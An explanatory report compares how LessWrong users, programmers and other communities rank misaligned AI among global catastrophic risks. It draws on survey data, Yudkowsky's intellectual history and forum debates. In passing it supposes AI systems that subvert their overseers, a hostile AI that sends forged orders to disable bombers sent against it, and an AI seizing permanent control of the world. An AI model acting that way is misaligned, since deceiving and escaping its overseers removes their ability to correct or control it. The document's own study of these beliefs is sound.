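# Who ranks misaligned AI as the greatest risk to humanity, and why: programmers, rationalists and other communities compared

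## The claim, and what it takes to test it

Misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Some people regard it as the greatest threat to humanity, above nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The usual account is that most of them are programmers or rationalists, two groups that overlap. The rationalist community grew up around the online forum LessWrong and is interested in how to reason well. Other groups put other threats first. Surveys can partly test the usual account, since many of these groups have answered them. It is harder to establish why a group would hold such a belief, and the possible reasons range from specialist knowledge to self-importance.

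Around the start of 2014, a LessWrong user offered one such reason, predicting that if several communities were asked what poses the greatest risk to humanity, each would name something close to its own concerns. Environmentalists would probably say global warming or pollution. Catholic bishops might say abortion or sexual immorality, and readers of a leftist blog might say growing inequality. On LessWrong, which has many computer scientists and programmers, many people would say "unfriendly AI", the forum's older name for misaligned AI. The user said outsiders should treat all such claims with caution, but didn't claim that any of these groups was wrong.

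Commenters objected that AI had come third in the forum's own survey, behind engineered pandemics and environmental collapse. The user then proposed a weaker claim, that computer scientists are more likely than other people to think AI is the biggest problem, even if most of them don't. One group's ranking can refute the original claim, but testing the weaker one requires asking several groups the same question. The weaker claim could be true even if every group ranked something else first.

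Another commenter cited a poll from an astronomy forum on the greatest danger of the 21st century. Nuclear war led with 19.8 per cent, followed by resource depletion with 10 per cent, while 9.4 per cent saw no threat at all. Asteroids had 8.4 per cent and AI had 4.5. The commenter offered this as a counterexample, and it does count against the strong version of the claim, because the forum's members did not rank asteroids first. It may slightly support the weak version, since only 3.6 per cent chose asteroids in the LessWrong survey. But the commenter did not give the forum's name, the date or the number of voters, and the two polls used different questions and answer options, so the comparison is not much of a test.

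One commenter in the thread reversed cause and effect, writing that people become environmentalists because they fear warming, rather than fearing warming because they are environmentalists. Another thought it more common for people to join a group for social reasons and then absorb the information that supports its fear. This commenter admitted having only anecdotes and knew of no social pressure to join LessWrong, but expected members who wanted to fit in to feel pressure to agree about AI. Both processes may happen together. The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued something similar about American protest groups in *Risk and Culture*. As their reviewer in The New York Review of Books summarised it, the organisation of such groups and the risks they protest against "help create each other".

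The journalist Dylan Matthews was blunter, writing in Vox that "the computer science majors have convinced each other" that computer science research is the best way to save the world. *No, CS majors didn't delude themselves*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a good objection. The people closest to a technology are naturally the first to notice its dangers, as physicists probably were with nuclear weapons. Anyone who dismisses worried experts as self-interested and worried laypeople as ignorant can't learn from anybody's judgement.

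The trouble is that knowledge and professional bias predict much the same survey result, namely specialists who worry about their own field. To tell the explanations apart one has to look for the places where they part ways:

- If selection explains the belief, newcomers already hold it when they arrive.
- If influence within the group explains it, concern grows with years of membership. (This sign is ambiguous, because members who don't share the worry may simply leave.)
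- If professional bias explains it, programmers who have never heard of LessWrong should worry more than comparable people in other jobs, and experts on other risks should favour their own subjects too, which a comparison with generalist forecasters can check.
- If technical knowledge explains it, concern should rise with knowledge of AI in particular, and AI researchers should worry more than other programmers.
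- If ideology or interest explains it, concern should follow people's politics, worldview or income more closely than what they know.

### The outcomes and the groups

People disagree about "the greatest risk" in large part because they interpret the phrase differently. As a commenter in the LessWrong thread pointed out, some take it to be about survival and others about the loss of a way of life. Two narrower terms are "global catastrophe" and "existential risk". A global catastrophe is a disaster that kills a large share of humanity; in the LessWrong surveys, the threshold was more than 90 per cent of people before 2100. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects.

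Under the second half of that definition, many writers would count an AI system taking permanent control of the world as an existential catastrophe even if it kept everyone alive. Bensinger (2021), in *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, quotes his earlier prediction about AI safety researchers, which concerned "a permanent and drastic reduction in the amount of value in our future" and did not mention extinction. Cremer and Kemp, in *Democratising Risk*, object to definitions of this type. They argue that the "techno-utopian approach" that dominates the study of existential risk measures disaster by the loss of very large quantities of value, so that a person's idea of a good future affects their estimate of the danger.

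Forecasters have tried to replace "value" with figures so that their questions have checkable answers. In *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies*, the forum user Jhrosenberg defines "unrecoverable collapse", one form of existential catastrophe, as either annual world economic output below $1 trillion, in 2022 dollars, or a population below one million. Either condition must begin before 2100 and last continuously for at least a million years. This test is so demanding that a war that killed 90% of people and set civilisation back five thousand years would not meet it, though it would easily count as a global catastrophe.

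The groups also need defining. Programmers write software, mostly for a living, and most do not build AI systems. AI researchers study or develop such systems; nearly all of them program, but they are a small share of programmers. The EA Forum's *Rationality community* describes the rationalist community as interested in probability-based reasoning, cognitive bias and existential risk, and as owing much to the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Scott Alexander. Its main gathering places are LessWrong and Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, formerly Slate Star Codex. Effective altruists try to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, and AI is only one of the causes they consider.

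These groups overlap heavily. In LessWrong's 2024 survey, about 58 per cent of those who gave a field worked or studied in computing, including 15 per cent in AI. Some 26 per cent called themselves effective altruists, and another 31 per cent answered "sorta". A result for LessWrong users is therefore largely a result for programmers. Separating the forum's influence from the profession's would require comparing LessWrong's programmers with programmers elsewhere, and with the forum's own lawyers and doctors.

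There is also no membership roll. Only 45 per cent of the people who answered that question in the LessWrong survey said without reservation that they belonged to the LessWrong community. Researchers at the Cultural Cognition Project, who study why people disagree about risks, similarly cannot observe the cultural "types" in their theory directly, so they infer a person's type from indicators such as worldview, politics and demographic traits. Surveys of rationalists usually rely only on whether respondents read a website and how they describe themselves.

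### Three questions that sound alike

People who discuss the greatest threat to humanity mix up three measurements. The first ranks disasters by how likely each is to kill more than 90 per cent of people before 2100. The second is the probability of a single threat, such as AI causing human extinction. The third ranks threats by how much good the next unit of money spent on each would do.

An invented respondent, Maria, shows how much the answers can differ. She thinks an engineered pandemic is slightly more likely than misaligned AI to kill 90 per cent of humanity. She also thinks a pandemic would almost certainly leave survivors on islands and in remote places, while a hostile AI system would search for them. She believes pandemic research already has a lot of money and AI safety research very little, so another $10 million would achieve more in AI safety.

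| Maria's estimates | Engineered pandemic | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of killing more than 90% of people before 2100 | 4% | 3% |
| Chance that such a disaster kills everyone | 5% | 90% |
| Resulting chance of extinction | 0.2% | 2.7% |
| Share of the risk that the next $10 million removes | 1/1,000 | 1/100 |
| Resulting fall in the chance of a 90% disaster | 0.004 points | 0.03 points |

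Maria names a pandemic when asked for the likeliest disaster. When asked about extinction from AI, she puts the chance at 2.7 per cent. That is more than thirteen times the figure she would give for pandemics, though the question doesn't ask her to compare the two. She would spend the next $10 million on AI, where it would buy seven and a half times as much safety. These answers are consistent. Yet if a hundred people with exactly her views were asked in a survey to name the likeliest disaster, none would choose AI, and a reader of the results might conclude that none of them thought AI especially dangerous.

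Her answer about money doesn't follow from her probabilities, either. Suppose she came to believe that nobody knows how to do useful AI safety research, and that $10 million would remove only one part in 2,000 of the risk. The chance of a 90 per cent disaster from AI would then fall by 0.0015 percentage points, less than the 0.004 points that pandemic work would achieve. If she wanted to prevent such disasters, she would fund the pandemic work, but she would still be as frightened of AI as before.

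Organisations have made the claim about money on its own. *Other Existential Risks*, a 2010 LessWrong post, gives its author's understanding of the position of the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on AI risk. The position was that, for an organisation with the institute's resources, the best way to prevent a global existential catastrophe "at the margin" (with the next bit of effort) was to promote research on friendly AI, oppose unsafe AI and encourage rational thought. A person could accept that and still think nuclear war was a more probable disaster.

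People outside these communities also set priorities that differ from how dangerous they think each risk is. Friedman (2014) surveyed 3,000 Americans about 100 life-threatening risks, asking them to compare the risks in pairs and separating their perceptions of each risk from their views on public policy. He argues that priorities reflect value judgements, such as which victims deserve more protection and where government should intervene, not just mistakes about how many people each risk kills.

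People who seem to be answering the same question may be answering different ones. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, who collects such estimates in a database, warned that most of them are not directly comparable. For instance, of two philosophers' estimates, Joseph Carlsmith's covers only the years before 2070 and one type of AI scenario, while Toby Ord's covers a century.

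### How far to trust the surveys

Most surveys of rationalists are opt-in, so anyone who sees the invitation can choose to answer. LessWrong's *Surveys*, the forum's index of its polls, goes back to 2009, and the method has changed little. In Screwtape (2025), *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey*, the organiser posts a link on the site and encourages readers to take part, including those who doubt that they are really rationalists. Turnout has ranged from 3,083 people in 2016 to 279 in 2024. Of those who answered a question about their use of the site in 2024, 27 per cent had written a post that reached the front page. The organiser attributed this high share to the sort of person who takes the survey.

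A larger sample reduces the error due to chance. With 279 people drawn at random, a result of 20 per cent could be off by about five points either way. With 5,975, the number who took part in Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025), it could be off by about one. But neither group was drawn at random, and adding more volunteers does not correct for differences between people who volunteer and people who do not.

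The bias is worst when people's worry about AI affects whether they are surveyed. In the discussion of *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, a commenter noted that people who think human-level AI is very far off have less reason to become AI safety leaders. Those who care about the present harms of AI often call themselves AI ethicists, and would be unlikely to attend a "summit on existential security". A survey of the summit's attendees can show how worried they are, but not that AI experts in general share the worry.

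A different weakness of surveys that start from a list of names is that most of the people on the list may not reply. AI Impacts' *AI hopes and fears in numbers* reports that 355 machine learning researchers answered and nearly four times as many did not. The organisers offered payment and kept the invitation vague, so that researchers could not easily decide whether to reply based on their opinions about AI risk. This probably helped, but if half of the respondents held some view and four in five of those invited did not reply, the true share among everyone invited could in principle be anywhere from 10 to 90 per cent.

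Results also depend on how a poll words its options. Newshub's *Question of the Day* (2020), a New Zealand poll on the biggest threat to humanity, put climate change at 36 per cent, disease at 34, nuclear war at 21 and asteroids at 9. These results add up to 100 without AI, so they don't measure how many voters feared it. The poll also ran in the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, under a story about an approaching asteroid. The LessWrong list does include AI, but it separates natural and engineered pandemics, which splits the vote of people who fear disease.

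A single word can also change what a survey question measures. The technology company AE Studio surveyed effective altruists and AI safety researchers. A commenter on its write-up, *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, questioned the use of "promising" to measure support for a cause. People may call a small, undeveloped cause promising and still think a large, established one should come first.

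## How the rationalist community formed around the problem of AI

LessWrong opened in 2009 as a forum about how to reason well. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had by then worked on artificial intelligence for more than ten years, and he hoped that some of the forum's readers would help him. The early history only partly supports the obvious explanation for the community's worry about AI, that people who were already worried, or disposed to worry, joined and stayed. The first members came because future technology excited them, and at least some of them, including Yudkowsky, feared superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) only after changing their minds.

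### From the mailing lists to the Singularity Institute

The journalist Tom Chivers, who wrote a book about the rationalists, describes them in The Irish Times' *Maybe the Rationalists are right* as an outgrowth of two older movements. Transhumanists hoped to become immortal or to copy their minds onto computers, and singularitarians expected AI to bring a glorious future. In the late 1990s some of these people talked on an email list called Extropians. An early member, in *My recollection of how this all got started*, can't remember how they found it but is "pretty sure nanobots or cryonics were involved". (Cryonics is the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them.)

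Yudkowsky posted there about "shock levels", his scale for how far an idea about future technology lies beyond what a person is used to. He then started a separate list, SL4, for ideas at level four, the most shocking. The biggest topic on SL4 was artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with abilities as broad as a human's. Members argued over whether it would be safe or dangerous by default, and Yudkowsky said it would be dangerous. The early member "was eventually convinced" but says some people from those days never were.

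Yudkowsky at first saw no danger in superintelligence. Around 1996, according to *The final book of rationality* (2018), a summary of his later essays, he thought that intelligence was essential to ethics and that superintelligence therefore implied "supermorality". On that view, there was every reason to build it quickly. He wanted to spend his life bringing about the Singularity, the point at which smarter-than-human intelligence transforms the world. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) listed the technologies and resources needed and proposed an institution for the purpose. The Singularity Institute followed in July 2000.

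Yudkowsky changed his mind over several years. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he asked whether a machine mind would be benevolent and described design features meant to make it so. But he later recalled in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that he still thought of friendliness as a precaution at the time, and didn't know whether a superintelligence that turned everything within reach into paperclips was possible.

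By Yudkowsky's account, a science-fiction story he never finished settled the matter. Its plot involved a physical effect that forced the future into a narrow range of outcomes without anything like a mind behind it. He already had two other examples of processes that produce unlikely results, human intelligence and natural selection, and with a third he saw what they had in common. He called anything that narrows the future to a small part of what is possible an optimisation process. A machine of this kind would steer towards whatever outcomes its goals specified, and greater intelligence would not improve those goals. He concluded that the AI design he had proposed in 1997 would have wiped out humanity and filled the reachable universe with tools that nobody would use.

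In his September 2008 essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky dates this realisation to late 2002. He decided not to build an AI until he knew it was safe, and he says this lost him a lot of status among people who respected only those with code to show. He now asks visitors to his website to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. His account of the change is from memory, and he admits he is unsure of the order of events and even the year. A commenter on *My Naturalistic Awakening* remembered most of the change happening about a year earlier.

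If the two memoirs are roughly accurate, the mailing lists attracted people who already took superintelligence seriously, and arguments later persuaded them that it would be dangerous. Two memoirs are weak evidence for this, especially since people who weren't persuaded had less reason to write about the community's origins.

Some of them did leave comments. Under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, objected that anyone trying to make AI friendly without a concrete design would probably miss important things and finish after someone else had built a powerful AGI. Another commenter called the approach "batty as hell" and Yudkowsky's method too vague to be useful.

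### Why Yudkowsky wrote about rationality

*History of Less Wrong* traces LessWrong to Yudkowsky's frustration that people on SL4 could not think in ways he considered obviously rational. He tried to teach them Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, and failed. He withdrew to do AI safety research by himself, made less progress than he wanted, and turned to teaching the reasoning skills he believed it needed. From November 2006 he wrote on Overcoming Bias, a group blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. His essays from these years, known as the Sequences, became the seed material for LessWrong in February 2009.

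He was open about his motives. Shortly before the forum opened, he wrote in *And Say No More of It* that he had spent years trying to launch a Singularity movement directly and that "it just wasn't getting traction". He wrote about rationality instead, partly because he planned to first "produce rationalists" and then try to recruit some of them. *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes* calls the institute an extreme case of a cause that people need unusual rationality to appreciate. He accepted that many of the rationalists he created would prefer other projects. He hoped that campaigners for atheism or the legalisation of marijuana would share the work of teaching rationality, since they too would gain from a more rational public.

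So the founder did intend a kind of selection. He would attract people with something other than AI, change how they thought, and then see which of them joined his cause. If the plan worked, its results would look like both selection and influence.

He also thought the plan would fail if AI took up too much of the conversation. At his request, LessWrong began with a two-month ban on discussing friendly AI and related topics. *Topic that must not be named*, a page on the forum's old wiki, confirms that the ban covered the Singularity and AGI and ran until the end of April 2009. Members joked about "The Institute that Must Not be Named". In *And Say No More of It*, Yudkowsky wrote that he had talked about the Singularity too much in the previous months and wanted to restore the balance. He feared that a forum meant for a general audience would narrow and disappear. He also thought the subject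 was bad for some people's mental health. He wrote that useful but dull work, such as handing out flyers, lost its appeal beside the prospect of building the AI.

The replies show that some readers were already interested in AI. One, who had arrived two months earlier for the AI material, begged Yudkowsky to bring it back. Another said that, with a concrete idea of how to build a strong AI, they would start coding at once and worry about friendliness only if the program worked well enough to make the question serious. Later, under the same essay, a commenter said the forum needed to separate from the institute. Someone replied that other causes could recruit there too, then wondered why none had done so, although Yudkowsky had repeatedly said they would be welcome. The ban kept AI out of the discussion for a couple of months, but it could do little to change the readership, which Yudkowsky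 had gathered partly by writing about AI and partly from SL4.

### How people found the forum

Later members mostly came by other routes. In LessWrong's 2023 survey of 558 people, the largest group had come through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long fan fiction that Yudkowsky wrote under the pen name Less Wrong. In it, Harry approaches magic as a scientist would.

| How respondents found LessWrong | Everyone | In the community for five years or less |
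|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* | 28.5% | 21.5% |
| Link on Slate Star Codex or Astral Codex Ten | 16.3% | 18.5% |
| A friend | 11.1% | 12.9% |
| Link on another blog | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Search engine | 7.5% | 8.3% |
| Effective altruism site | 4.0% | 6.6% |

The novel is about thinking well, so readers who followed it to the forum had shown an interest in Yudkowsky's ideas about reasoning, not in AI. That counts against the simplest selection explanation, in which people frightened of AI went looking for others who shared their fear. Selection could still have happened less directly, because people who enjoy a very long story about a boy who distrusts intuition and reasons from first principles may also be unusually receptive to an abstract argument about machines that don't yet exist. The question about referrals can't settle this, because it records where people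 came from and not what they believed when they arrived.

Once there, many of them read a great deal of Yudkowsky's writing. Of the respondents, 38.2 per cent had read all or nearly all of the Sequences, and only 9 per cent had never heard of them or never looked. The collection includes the essays in which he describes coming to fear AI. But this survey, too, probably attracted the keenest readers. The share who had read everything rose by about ten points between 2016 and 2022, and the organiser guessed that fewer people had found the 2022 survey and that those who did were disproportionately devoted to the site.

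### Selection or influence

If selection explains why members worry about AI, newcomers should already be worried when they join, whereas under influence their worry should grow over the years. How people found the forum offers another test. Under selection, people who came from an effective altruism site, where AI was already a prominent cause, should arrive more worried than Harry Potter fans and stay more worried. Under influence, that difference should fade, and worry should grow fastest among people who read the Sequences or go to meetups.

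Because some members leave, the share of long-standing members who regard misaligned AI as the greatest threat does not by itself show whether the community persuaded anyone. Suppose that 40 of 100 newcomers already hold this view. If nobody changes their mind but half of the other 60 lose interest and leave within five years, 40 of the remaining 70 hold it, or 57 per cent. If instead nobody leaves and 17 of the 60 come to share the view, the figure is also 57 per cent.

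Telling the cases apart would require surveying the same people repeatedly, including those who had left. Each LessWrong survey covers only the people who choose to answer it. Only 31 per cent of the 2023 respondents said they had taken an earlier one, so comparing years largely means comparing different people.

In the 2023 survey, 60 per cent of respondents had never been to a LessWrong meetup, and 73 per cent had no other in-person contact with the community in their everyday lives. The median respondent spent ten minutes a day on the site. Pressure from friends and housemates may matter a lot in Berkeley, where many rationalists live near one another, but it can't explain the beliefs of someone in Poland who only reads a few posts. For most respondents, any influence the community had on their beliefs must have come through reading.

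Evidence about dissenters who left is even weaker. Hanson, who had argued with Yudkowsky over whether AI would suddenly leap ahead of humanity, did not move to the new forum, and Overcoming Bias became his personal blog. The institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), later published their debate as a book, Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Hanson already had a blog and kept it, so it would be a stretch to call him a dissenter who was driven out.

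A larger departure began around 2013, when many core members stopped posting. Deku-shrub and colleagues attribute this to the growing in-person community in the San Francisco Bay Area, other projects, and writers' desire for a voice of their own. Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex began that February, according to the *Timeline of the rationality community*. None of these reasons involves disagreement about AI, and Alexander's blog later brought LessWrong more new members than any other source except the Harry Potter novel. However, people who edit a community's wiki are those who stayed, and they may not know why quiet readers left.

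Dissent can also fade without anyone leaving or changing their mind. In *How do you feel about LessWrong these days*, a member says they used to post unusual ideas on the forum straight away but no longer do, because they expect a discouraging response. They blame the ageing of the community: "What was once radical eventually congeals into dogma." The complaint isn't specifically about AI, but if sceptics of AI risk behave the same way, the forum's posts will show more agreement than exists among its readers, and a survey will reflect readers' views more accurately than the front page does.

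### AI takes over the forum

In 2009 Yudkowsky wanted friendly AI to be one of several causes that members of the forum "sometimes discussed". Activity peaked between 2011 and 2013, then fell so far that *A brief history of LessWrong* reports some people declared the site dead. A team under Oliver Habryka took over in 2017 and revived it.

By 2023 AI was a major topic on LessWrong. *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* reports that 408 members voted on the best posts of that year and ranked first a post on AI control, the study of how to get useful work safely out of AI systems that may be trying to subvert their overseers. The voting rules favour established members because voting power rises with karma, the points users collect when others like what they write. Most long-term users had about eight or nine times the basic voting power, so the result is better evidence of what the forum's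 veterans valued than of what drew newcomers.

The organiser of the 2023 survey asked whether it had been good for the world that LessWrong had become "extremely heavy" in AI alignment content over the previous three years. (Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend.) The 452 people who answered gave a mean score of 6.7 on a scale from 1 to 10. About 40 per cent chose 8 or higher, and 20 per cent chose 4 or lower. The question was about the effect on the world, so members who found the posts tedious could still have given a high score. When respondents wrote in their own words what was best and worst about the forum, "AI content" was a common answer to both questions, and "echo chamber" was another common complaint. The results leave out anyone who had already left the forum because of the change.

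Progress in AI is enough to explain why the topic grew when it did, without selection or influence, because it gave newcomers and veterans the same reason to worry more at the same time. In the 2022 survey, half of the respondents expected the Singularity sooner than three quarters of respondents had in 2016. The organiser thought the shift made sense given how much had happened in AI in between.

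It does make selection more likely from then on, though. More than half of the 2023 respondents had found the community within the previous five years, and the later they joined, the clearer it was that the forum was about AI. People could also hear about the danger outside LessWrong by then. Chivers observes in The Irish Times that the concern had become much more mainstream, partly through the efforts of Yudkowsky and the rationalists. A recent member who arrived already worried may have picked up the worry from someone the rationalists had influenced, but a survey would still count that person as a case of selection.

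### The 2025 book

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and they call for an international halt to efforts to build one. In 2009 Yudkowsky thought he needed to train people to reason before he could recruit them. With this book, he and Soares instead took their conclusion directly to the general public.

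It became a New York Times bestseller, and reviewers disagreed sharply about it. The Guardian's David Shariatmadari took the warning seriously, while Jacob Aron in New Scientist thought the argument superficially appealing but fatally flawed. Some critics were themselves worried about AI. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, was disappointed that the authors had neither updated their views in light of recent AI research nor answered the objections to their older arguments. Clara Collier, the editor of Asterisk, a magazine close to the same circles, shared the concern but thought the case was badly made.

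## What LessWrong users answered when asked

All five LessWrong surveys held from 2011 to 2016 included a question about which disaster was most likely to wipe out more than 90 per cent of humanity before 2100. An engineered pandemic got the most votes every time, and unfriendly AI came second or third with about one vote in six. The usual claim that rationalists rank AI as the greatest risk is therefore false for those years and that question. However, the same surveys contain signs that members cared about AI more than this ranking suggests.

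### Five rankings

| | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,090 | 1,195 | 1,636 | 1,503 | 3,083 |
| Engineered pandemic | 17.8% | 23.0% | 22.8% | 20.6% | 22.5% |
| Unfriendly AI | 16.5% | 13.5% | 14.2% | 16.2% | 17.2% |
| Nuclear war | 13.9% | 13.1% | 12.8% | 15.8% | 20.6% |
| Environmental collapse | 13.3% | 14.5% | 15.3% | 14.5% | 16.0% |
| Economic or political collapse | 12.3% | 11.6% | 10.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% |
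| Natural pandemic | 8.2% | 8.4% | 8.8% | 7.5% | 7.6% |
| Asteroid | 4.2% | 3.6% | 3.9% | 4.3% | 4.1% |
| Nanotechnology | 4.2% | 4.1% | 3.5% | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| AI's share of votes for these eight | 18.3% | 14.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% | 17.6% |

*2011 Survey Results* lists ecological collapse at 12.3 per cent, but it received 145 of 1,090 votes, which is 13.3 per cent. This report uses the corrected figure.

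The bottom row is there because the organisers changed how they calculated percentages. Up to 2014 they divided by everyone who took the survey, including people who skipped the question. In 2016, when nearly half skipped it, they divided only by those who answered. AI's share of votes for the eight listed disasters was 17.6 per cent in both 2014 and 2016, although the organisers reported a rise of one percentage point.

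Nuclear war's share rose from 17.2 to 21.1 per cent on the same basis. The 2016 organiser could not tell whether world politics or new respondents caused the rise. New respondents are a plausible cause, since the survey was about twice the size of the previous one. In one of its tables, 837 people belonged to the community around Slate Star Codex and 354 to LessWrong.

The order below first place doesn't mean much. In 2014 AI beat nuclear war by five votes, and a slightly different set of volunteers could easily have reversed that order. First place was also close in 2011, when engineered pandemics led AI by 14 votes, and in 2016, when they led nuclear war by 29. Engineered pandemics had a much larger lead in the other three years, even though natural pandemics were a separate option. Together, the two took 29 to 34 per cent of the votes for listed disasters.

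Fewer people answered the surveys after 2016, about 300 in 2017 and 61 in 2020. The 2023 survey had 558 respondents, but its published results don't include a ranking of disasters, so they can't show whether AI had moved into first place by then. Some of the other answers make it plausible.

### Programmers against the rest of the forum

The LessWrong user who predicted that every community would name a danger close to its own interests noted in response to these rankings that only about a third of the forum worked in computing. Concern about misaligned AI might therefore be much stronger among the programmers than the modest overall share suggests.

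Another member looked this up and found that, of the respondents who worked in programming and IT, academic computer science or AI, 14.4 per cent had chosen unfriendly AI and 23.7 per cent an engineered pandemic. The member didn't name the survey, but it was almost certainly the 2012 one, whose results appear in the thread as the latest. Among all respondents that year, the figures were 13.5 and 23 per cent.

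That comparison slightly understates the gap, because "all respondents" includes the programmers. About 455 people worked in computing, so roughly 65 of them must have chosen AI. About 95 of the other 730 or so respondents, or 13 per cent, also chose it. The gap is about 1.4 percentage points, but an estimate from random samples of this size could be off by about four points either way. If the member used the 2013 data after all, the gap is smaller, since 14.2 per cent of all respondents chose AI that year.

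Programmers on LessWrong were hardly more likely to rank AI as the greatest risk than the forum's lawyers, psychologists and economists. This counts against the idea that writing software for a living makes people exaggerate the danger of software, and equally against the idea that people who can program see a danger others miss. We can learn almost nothing from this comparison about expertise in AI, because only 39 of the respondents worked in that field.

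The comparison is limited because it includes only people who found LessWrong and stayed long enough to fill in a survey. If programming makes people more receptive to arguments about AI, and receptive people are the ones who join, then the few lawyers who join will be unusually receptive and will answer much as the programmers do. The survey would then show little difference between the professions, even though programming had a large effect on who joined. People in computing made up 38 per cent of respondents in 2012, so something about the work, or about the people who choose it, seems to draw them to the site.

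The user also replied that LessWrong's share for AI was very high compared with most communities, but gave no figures for any of them. If so, LessWrong's non-programmers were about as unusual as its programmers, and both groups shared the forum, or whatever had made them want to join it.

### Committed members chose AI more often

A comment on the 2011 results provides better evidence for the forum's influence. The commenter combined karma, time in the community, and how much of Yudkowsky's Sequences a person had read into one score for commitment. Among 822 respondents, those with higher scores were more likely to name unfriendly AI as the likeliest disaster. They also expected the Singularity sooner and thought a catastrophe before 2100 more probable. All three links were statistically significant (p < 0.01), but the comment doesn't give their size, so committed members might have chosen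 AI slightly more often than casual readers or several times as often.

Long-standing members can differ from newcomers simply because the forum attracted different people in its early days. The commenter found that committed members were more libertarian, but only because the longest-standing ones had come from Overcoming Bias, which had a libertarian readership. When the commenter removed time in the community from the score, the political difference disappeared but the link with AI remained.

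That makes influence more likely but doesn't prove it. People who were already fascinated by AI when they came to LessWrong have more reason to read hundreds of Yudkowsky's essays, and more to say in discussions that earn karma. The survey collected answers at only one point in time, so it can't show whether the reading or the worry came first.

The organisers of the 2013 survey concluded that time on LessWrong does not change people's views, because the number of years people had spent in the community was not correlated with anything particularly interesting. Their result and the 2011 comment can both be right, since the organisers looked only at numerical answers, which leaves out the choice of disaster, and did not include reading of the Sequences.

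*2014 Survey Results* includes a question on how far people agreed with the mission of MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute. People who agreed more strongly also tended to give higher probabilities that someone now living will reach the age of 1,000 (a correlation of 0.29), that the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is right (0.26), and that the frozen dead can be revived (0.22). The organiser thought the data contained an "Agrees with the Sequences Factor".

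These correlations are weak, but the one with many worlds needs explaining, because whether the universe constantly branches has no bearing on whether a machine would pursue goals its makers did not intend. Knowing how to program doesn't help someone judge the physics, either. Yudkowsky argues for both ideas in the Sequences, so the simplest explanation is that some readers took both from him, although both may just appeal to the same kind of person.

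### The likeliest disaster and the worst one

When the 2011 results came out, one member thought they looked bad for the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, because 38.5 per cent of respondents had read at least three quarters of the Sequences but only 16.5 per cent had chosen AI. The member asked whether the subject was too hard, whether the institute had explained it badly, or whether the respondents were right not to choose AI. Someone replied that if 83.5 per cent had chosen AI, people would have taken it as evidence of groupthink. Another member had expected LessWrong to overestimate the danger, given why the forum existed, and said the figures reduced this suspicion but did not remove it.

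Other members objected that the question was about the most likely disaster, not the most worrying one. As one put it, a person can think without contradiction that AI is half as probable as nuclear war and a thousand times as bad. AI would then account for 500 times as much expected harm, but that person's correct answer to the survey would still be nuclear war.

The 2100 deadline also reduced the number of votes for AI. In 2011, half of those who gave a date for the Singularity put it at 2080 or later, and a quarter put it at 2150 or later. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2150 can believe it will kill everyone and still have no reason to name it as the most likely disaster before 2100. One member had given 2350 as the date for the Singularity. Another pointed out that unfriendly AI depended on a breakthrough whose timing nobody could predict, whereas an engineered pandemic might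 be possible fairly soon.

A commenter on the 2012 results observed that humanity might recover from a disaster that killed 95 per cent of people, while one that killed 5 per cent might prevent it from ever settling space. Because the survey defines disasters by their death toll, it counts only the first. It would also exclude an AI system that took permanent control of the world but left most people alive.

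Some disasters fit more than one answer. After the 2013 survey, a member asked those who had voted for AI why they did not fear nanotechnology or biotechnology more. The member argued that hostile people could use simpler AI to develop nanotechnological or biological weapons well before any machine had dangerous goals of its own. Anyone persuaded by this would have voted for a pandemic or nanotechnology, even though the disaster they feared involved AI. Another member replied that self-copying nanomachines released by accident would probably run out of fuel or be bombed, whereas a hostile AI would have anticipated the bombers and sent forged orders to dismantle the planes for maintenance.

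One member argued that AI could deserve priority even if it were not a major threat. If other disasters were certain to kill everyone in 2100 and only a friendly superintelligence could prevent them, building one would be the most important task in the world. The objection was that if friendly AI takes 50 years and a pandemic could come within 20, somebody has to deal with the pandemic without its help. This member was happy for a few people to work on AI while others worked on the nearer dangers.

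In 2012, almost a third of respondents chose one of the two kinds of pandemic. One member was surprised and wondered whether the forum was discussing the wrong existential risks, but a ranking by likelihood isn't enough to answer that.

### What members supported and paid for

Some LessWrong users supported work on AI without ranking AI as the likeliest disaster. In the 2014 survey, 1,412 people rated their agreement with MIRI's mission from 1 to 5. The median answer was 4, and at least a quarter, or about 350 people, gave the top rating of 5. Only 244 people in the whole survey named AI as the likeliest disaster, so at least 100 of those who gave a 5 named a different disaster or none.

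In the 2016 survey, respondents reported giving far more to MIRI over the past year than to charities working against nuclear war, though they ranked nuclear war as the more likely disaster.

| Recipient, 2016 survey | Total given | People reporting a gift |
|---|---|---|
| Against Malaria Foundation | $483,935 | 254 |
| MIRI | $141,793 | 100 |
| Charities against global warming | $13,012 | 53 |
| Charities against nuclear existential risk | $491 | 6 |

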